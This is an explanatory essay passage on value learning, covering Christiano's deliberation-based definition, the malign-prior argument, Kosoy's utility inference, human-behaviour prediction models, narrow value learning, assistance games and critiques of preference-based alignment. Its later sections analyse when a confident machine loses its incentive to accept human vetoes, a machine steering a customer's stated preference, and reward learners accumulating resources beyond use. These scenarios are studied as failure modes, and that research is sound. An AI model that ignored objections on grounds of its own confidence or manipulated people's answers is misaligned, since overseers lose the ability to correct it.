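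This approach still needs the normative assumption that the system should pursue what the person concludes under these conditions. Someone who took the anti-greedy decomposition seriously would expect that conclusion to be the worst possible. But the assumption is much easier to accept than a detailed theory of human error. In the discussion of *25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from stuart*, which concerns June Ku's procedure for matching brains to decision algorithms, one reader preferred Christiano's design because it takes fewer positions on the nature of morality.

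The person could judge either outcomes or actions. Christiano's *Indirect decision theory* compares a system that maximises the expected value of U(w), how good the person would judge the world w to be after reflection, with one that maximises U′(a), the same judgement about an action a. Judging actions avoids having to define a "world" in the system's own terms. Christiano was unsure whether judging actions could satisfactorily replace judging outcomes, because maximising U(w) might be a useful principle for organising a system.

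### What the simplest program might be

In *Hazards for formal specifications*, a few months before he published the definition, Christiano discussed a problem with the definition's first step. The simplest program that reproduces a person's responses may describe the whole universe instead of the person.

A human brain has roughly 10¹⁴ connections, so describing one directly would take a very long program. If the universe follows short deterministic laws from a simple beginning, a short program could instead contain those laws and directions for finding the person. Specifying one cubic metre and one second in the observable universe takes only about 330 bits. Such a program would reproduce the record, but it would not isolate the person from the rest of the universe, so it might be unclear how to move them into the imagined setting. If the laws involve chance, the program would also have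 to list the random events that shaped the person, which could make it far longer.

The program might also contain other agents with an interest in the result. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* examines this danger for the Solomonoff prior, which gives shorter programs more weight. Some short programs describe universes with intelligent inhabitants. If the inhabitants of one such universe worked out that somebody elsewhere would use a simple program to define a person's values, they could arrange for their program to reproduce the person's record exactly and then give answers that suit themselves once the deliberation starts. Checking the program against the record would not reveal this, because the program departs from the person's behaviour only after the record ends.

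Researchers disagree about how seriously to take this. *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* points out that no program can compute the Solomonoff prior, so the inhabitants could not use it themselves or simulate anyone who did, at least in a strict sense. This leaves it unclear how they would find the universes where their influence mattered. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* suggests that if a sound method of reasoning gives weight to the possibility that outsiders control what we see, perhaps we should too, in which case their influence is not an attack. The post's author later became somewhat less confident of this.

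A predictor engineers could build would be too small to contain a universe, so this danger applies mainly to the idealised definition. But any predictor can match a record and still give wrong answers to questions unlike those in it.

### Thinking for centuries in an unfamiliar place

The modelled person's responses during two hundred years alone with an unlimited computer are extrapolations from ordinary life, because nobody has a record of a person thinking in those conditions. Small errors can build up. If the model had a 99.9% chance of getting through each day without seriously departing from what the person would have thought, it would have only a 2.6% chance of getting through ten years. Some departures would not matter, since people can reach the same conclusion by different routes, but an error that made the modelled person less careful could make later errors more likely.

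Christiano's partial answer is that if a small error in a model of the brain quickly leads to bad predictions, observations will quickly rule the model out. This helps with errors that show up in ordinary behaviour, but not with those that appear only after decades of solitude.

Even with a perfect model of a person's brain, someone has to design the setting in which it deliberates. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* considers whether that setting should include hunger. Hungry people think less clearly and are less generous, but knowing what hunger is like may be part of what makes people care about others' suffering. The designers also have to choose whose brain to model and how long to run the deliberation. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* argues that such technical choices hide value judgements, and that people have better intuitions about right and wrong than about how many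 centuries a simulation should last.

The canteen customer's case is similar. In a quiet room with no food in sight, the customer is in much the same position as when ordering a day ahead, and may well conclude that salad is better. With a warm cake on the desk, the customer might conclude that enjoying food matters more. So a designer who chooses the quiet room gives reflection more weight than appetite before the customer considers either.

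These choices would matter less if almost everyone who thought for long enough reached the same conclusions. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* allows that the right answer might be so obvious that anyone would eventually notice it, but argues that this is too uncertain to stake the future on. If the person settles on something slightly wrong, a powerful optimiser could greatly magnify the error.

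Some critics add that we can already describe how the deliberation might fail, for example if isolation makes the person strange or they fall for a seductive but terrible vision of the future. If we can recognise these outcomes as failures, then "values" cannot simply mean whatever the deliberation produces. This is a good objection to the proposal as a definition of values, but a weaker one to using it to choose a goal, because the modelled person can know about the same dangers and take precautions.

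### Real people instead of imagined ones

In 2021 Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu outlined a version that relies less on unfamiliar settings. It asks what real people would say in futures the AI system could bring about, where the system protects them and gives them time to think. A person today can delegate the judgement to a slightly wiser future person, who can delegate it again. Christiano wanted a definition that a system could evaluate using fairly easy predictions about people and the predictions about the future that it would need for its own planning.

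Several problems remain. A long chain of delegation may lead to an improbable future that the system predicts badly. People in a possible future may also be reluctant to condemn it, because the system may then choose a different future in which they never exist.

The system must also report its predictions truthfully, even about things that the person asking cannot check. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, are pessimistic about training a system to be honest about features of the world that are hidden from the person questioning it. The 2021 version avoids inferring people's values but depends on extracting the system's beliefs.

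### Deliberation or inferred utility

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of AI, debated with Christiano whether a system should predict a person's deliberation or infer a utility function directly. Her method would search for the utility function that makes it most reasonable to describe the person as an intelligent agent pursuing it. She thought such a function must exist in some sense, because otherwise it would be unclear what makes any choice right or wrong. People who notice a bias in themselves usually say they acted stupidly, not that they don't know what they want.

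Christiano asked what this method would find if it studied a committee whose members wanted different things. The right answer seems to be a bargain between them. Kosoy showed that if the members cooperate efficiently, so that no other plan would help one without hurting another, their joint choices fit a weighted sum of their utility functions. Christiano replied that real committees have usually not reached an efficient compromise, and he did not see how to recover one from their present decisions except by working out how they would deliberate. He thought a person might be much like such a committee.

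Kosoy answered with the example of a patient who wants whichever pill works and at first expects it to be the homeopathic one. A trial then favours conventional medicine. When rushed, the patient ignores the trial and takes the homeopathic pill, but given time to think, they see what the trial implies and take the conventional one. Kosoy's method would infer that the patient wants effective treatment, even if they are nearly always in a hurry, because it treats hurried choices as the result of limited reasoning. But this inference depends on the assumption that more thinking makes choices better, and Christiano's proposal depends on a very similar one.

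Kosoy considered her approach more feasible because no system could run centuries of simulated thought, but a system might learn to infer goals by practising on artificial agents whose utility functions the programmers had chosen. Schwarzer and colleagues later tested similar training on mazes and robot arms. Christiano objected that the practice would carry over only if the system could not tell the artificial agents from people, and he expected powerful AI to arrive before anyone could build such agents. Kosoy thought the agents would need to be only as complex as the system's own model of a person.

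Christiano's approach has an advantage in modelling the person, because researchers can test predictions of behaviour but cannot test extracted values. However, nobody could check a prediction of what the person would conclude after a century of deliberation. Predicting deliberation is safer than extracting values if the main danger is mistaking a person's errors for their values, but it is of little use if no system can estimate the result.

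### How well can anyone predict a person?

Using a person's own judgement in this way requires a model that predicts the person well in new situations. One of the broadest models of human choice so far is Centaur, which Marcel Binz and colleagues published in 2025 in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They converted 160 psychology experiments, with more than ten million choices by over 60,000 people, into text and trained a version of the language model Llama 3.1 to predict each choice.

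In all but one experiment, Centaur predicted the choices of participants who were not in its training data better than the specialised psychological models did. On average, it gave the choice a person made a probability of about 64%, compared with 57% for the specialised models. These are geometric averages, which penalise confident errors heavily. Centaur also predicted choices well when the researchers changed an experiment's cover story or structure.

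Critics doubt that Centaur works like a human mind. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found that it could recall 256 digits, while people usually manage about seven. Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the instructions for some tasks with an order always to give the same answer. A person would have obeyed, but Centaur often continued to predict people's choices under the original instructions. It had apparently learned patterns in the sequences of answers without using the instructions as a person would. This is a serious fault in a model of deliberation, because the modelled person has to respond sensibly to a setting that no experiment has included.

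Joon Sung Park and colleagues tried to model particular people in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024). An AI interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. The researchers then gave each transcript to GPT-4o and asked it to answer surveys as that person would. GPT-4o matched about 69% of a person's answers to questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. When these people retook the survey two weeks later, they matched about 81% of their own earlier answers. The often-quoted accuracy of 85% is the 69% divided by the 81%.

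The models did less well in economic games, where their correlation with people's choices was 66% of the correlation between people's choices on the two occasions. People may also flatter themselves when talking to an interviewer, as the canteen customer did when ordering in advance.

Later results were less impressive. In 2025 a team including Tianyi Peng and Olivier Toubia compared people with models built from their earlier answers to hundreds of questions. Across 19 studies and 164 outcomes, the correlation between a person's answers and their model's averaged only about 0.2, and the models' answers varied less than people's. A model can match many of a person's answers because most people give similar ones. The correlation better measures whether the model captures how people differ from one another, which matters if it will make decisions on a particular person's behalf.

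These models can help researchers plan surveys and experiments, and newer language models may improve on them. But nobody has shown that such a model can follow one person's thinking for a month, and Christiano's definition may require a model to do so for centuries.

### Learning only what someone is trying to do now

A less demanding approach avoids the question of what people ultimately want. Christiano's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning* describes a narrow system that learns the immediate aims behind what a person is doing, such as making an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, or fixing a bug in a program without adding new ones. It does not substitute very different short-term goals on the grounds that they would serve the person better in the long run. Where a person's preferences are unclear or conflict, it is enough for the system to do at least as well as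 a person would, and to make changes that people would reliably recognise as improvements.

Christiano thinks narrow learning can go further than it seems, despite the objection that people will eventually want AI systems to make long-term plans far better than their own. A system could use all its ingenuity to pursue people's clear intermediate goals, such as staying in control of their machines, acquiring resources and understanding what they want, while leaving the final aims to its users. It could also help them deliberate with fewer errors or carry out sophisticated plans one step at a time.

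A narrow system still needs a model of mistakes, although a smaller one. Fixing a bug requires recognising that the programmer did not intend the program to crash. Most people would agree about that, but they might disagree about moving cake out of the customer's sight, because the customer might welcome this the day before and resent it at the counter. A cautious narrow system would serve whatever the customer ordered without trying to resolve the conflict, much as Bernheim and Rangel's rule leaves salad and cake unranked.

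The system also has to know which of a person's aims are only means to something else. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) argues that common methods of learning rewards fail to make this distinction. They tend to give a high reward to situations that a person expects to lead to good things, even if the situations bring no benefit in themselves. Suppose the customer gets to the canteen early to avoid the queue. A system that treats arriving early as a reward may send the customer there early when there is no queue, or even when the canteen is closed. The same error could be much worse for a goal such as acquiring resources, because the system might keep accumulating them long after they stopped being useful to anyone.

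### Asking while acting

A system can also learn what someone wants while helping them, rather than finding it all out first. In 2016 Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues formalised this as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, now often called an assistance game. A person and a machine act in the same environment and receive the same reward, but only the person knows the reward function. The machine starts by assigning probabilities to the possible reward functions, then updates them as it observes the person's behaviour. As Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* explains, the machine's goal is to maximise the person's utility function.

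This gives the machine a reason to ask questions. Suppose a canteen robot assigns equal probability to the temptation and self-image readings. Salad is worth 1.39 more than cake under the first and 0.85 less under the second, so always serving salad has an expected gain over cake of 0.5 × 1.39 − 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.27. If the robot could find out which reading was right, it would serve salad under the first and cake under the second, for an expected gain of 0.5 × 1.39 = 0.695. Finding out is therefore worth about 0.43.

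The robot then asks, and the customer says "salad". Under the temptation reading, the customer would sincerely give this answer perhaps 80% of the time. Under the self-image reading, the customer would give it just as often, to make a good impression. The answer therefore leaves the probabilities at 50% each. The robot would learn something only if it assumed that people answer such questions more honestly than they fill in order forms.

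Assistance games can also give a machine an incentive to let people stop it. Suppose it estimates that a plan has a 70% chance of being worth 1 to the person and a 30% chance of being worth −1. Acting without asking has an expected value of 0.4. If the person can veto the plan and makes the wrong decision with probability e, the expected value is 0.7(1 − e) − 0.3e, or 0.7 − e. The machine should therefore allow the veto if it estimates that the person errs less than 30% of the time. In a similar case, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found in 2017 that a machine has less incentive to defer to people the less rational it estimates them to be.

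The machine also has less reason to defer as it becomes more confident. Once it thinks the plan has a 99% chance of being good, it should allow a veto only if the person errs less than 1% of the time. This is one form of Eliezer Yudkowsky's problem of fully updated deference. Ignoring the person's objections may do little harm if the machine has learned the right reward function. But if its model of the person's mistakes is wrong, it can become equally confident of a wrong reward function, and will then treat the objections as further mistakes.

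A badly designed machine might influence the answers it receives. Suppose a customer hasn't decided whether they want a parcel delivered to their home or their office, and the office is easier to reach. A machine that scores itself against whatever preference the customer eventually states could persuade them to choose the office. Designers can prevent this by treating the preference as a fact that the machine can discover but not change. But if a customer's wishes really change with the situation, the designers would have to decide which wish to treat as the fact.

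### Whether preferences are the right thing to look for

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2024) argues that researchers should stop treating preferences as the target of alignment. It criticises four connected ideas: that people approximately maximise the satisfaction of their preferences, that rational agents should maximise expected utility, that an AI system serving one person should satisfy that person's preferences as far as possible, and that a system serving many people should do the same for their combined preferences. It observes that most approaches to alignment, including inverse reinforcement learning and training on human comparisons, assume at least two of these.

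They object that preferences leave out the content of people's values. For example, one customer may choose salad over cake out of concern for animals, another for their health and a third because they promised their partner. A helper who knew only that all three prefer salad to cake could not tell which of them would mind bacon in the salad. A utility function also cannot represent a person's inability to compare some options, such as the salads and the cake in Thornley's example.

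Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems instead follow standards suited to their social roles, such as that of an assistant, and that the people affected negotiate those standards. In the canteen, the standards might require the robot to serve what people order, answer questions about ingredients truthfully and not push anyone towards a dish. The robot could follow them without knowing whether a customer prefers salad or cake.

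A defender of preferences could reply that the first objection depends on how one describes the options, as with Sen's guest and the last apple. If the options include "salad with bacon" and "salad after promising to eat cake", the three customers' complete preferences differ. But this does not explain why a customer minds the bacon.

It is also hard to write a role's standards without mentioning what people want. Doctors and financial advisers must act in their clients' interests, so they must work out what a client wants when the client's words and actions conflict. The canteen could avoid this by requiring the robot to follow the latest order, but that rule favours the choice made at the counter over the one made a day ahead. If the customers negotiated the rule, they might vote a day ahead to ban cake and then complain about the ban at lunch, and the canteen would have to decide whether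 the vote or the complaints should count.
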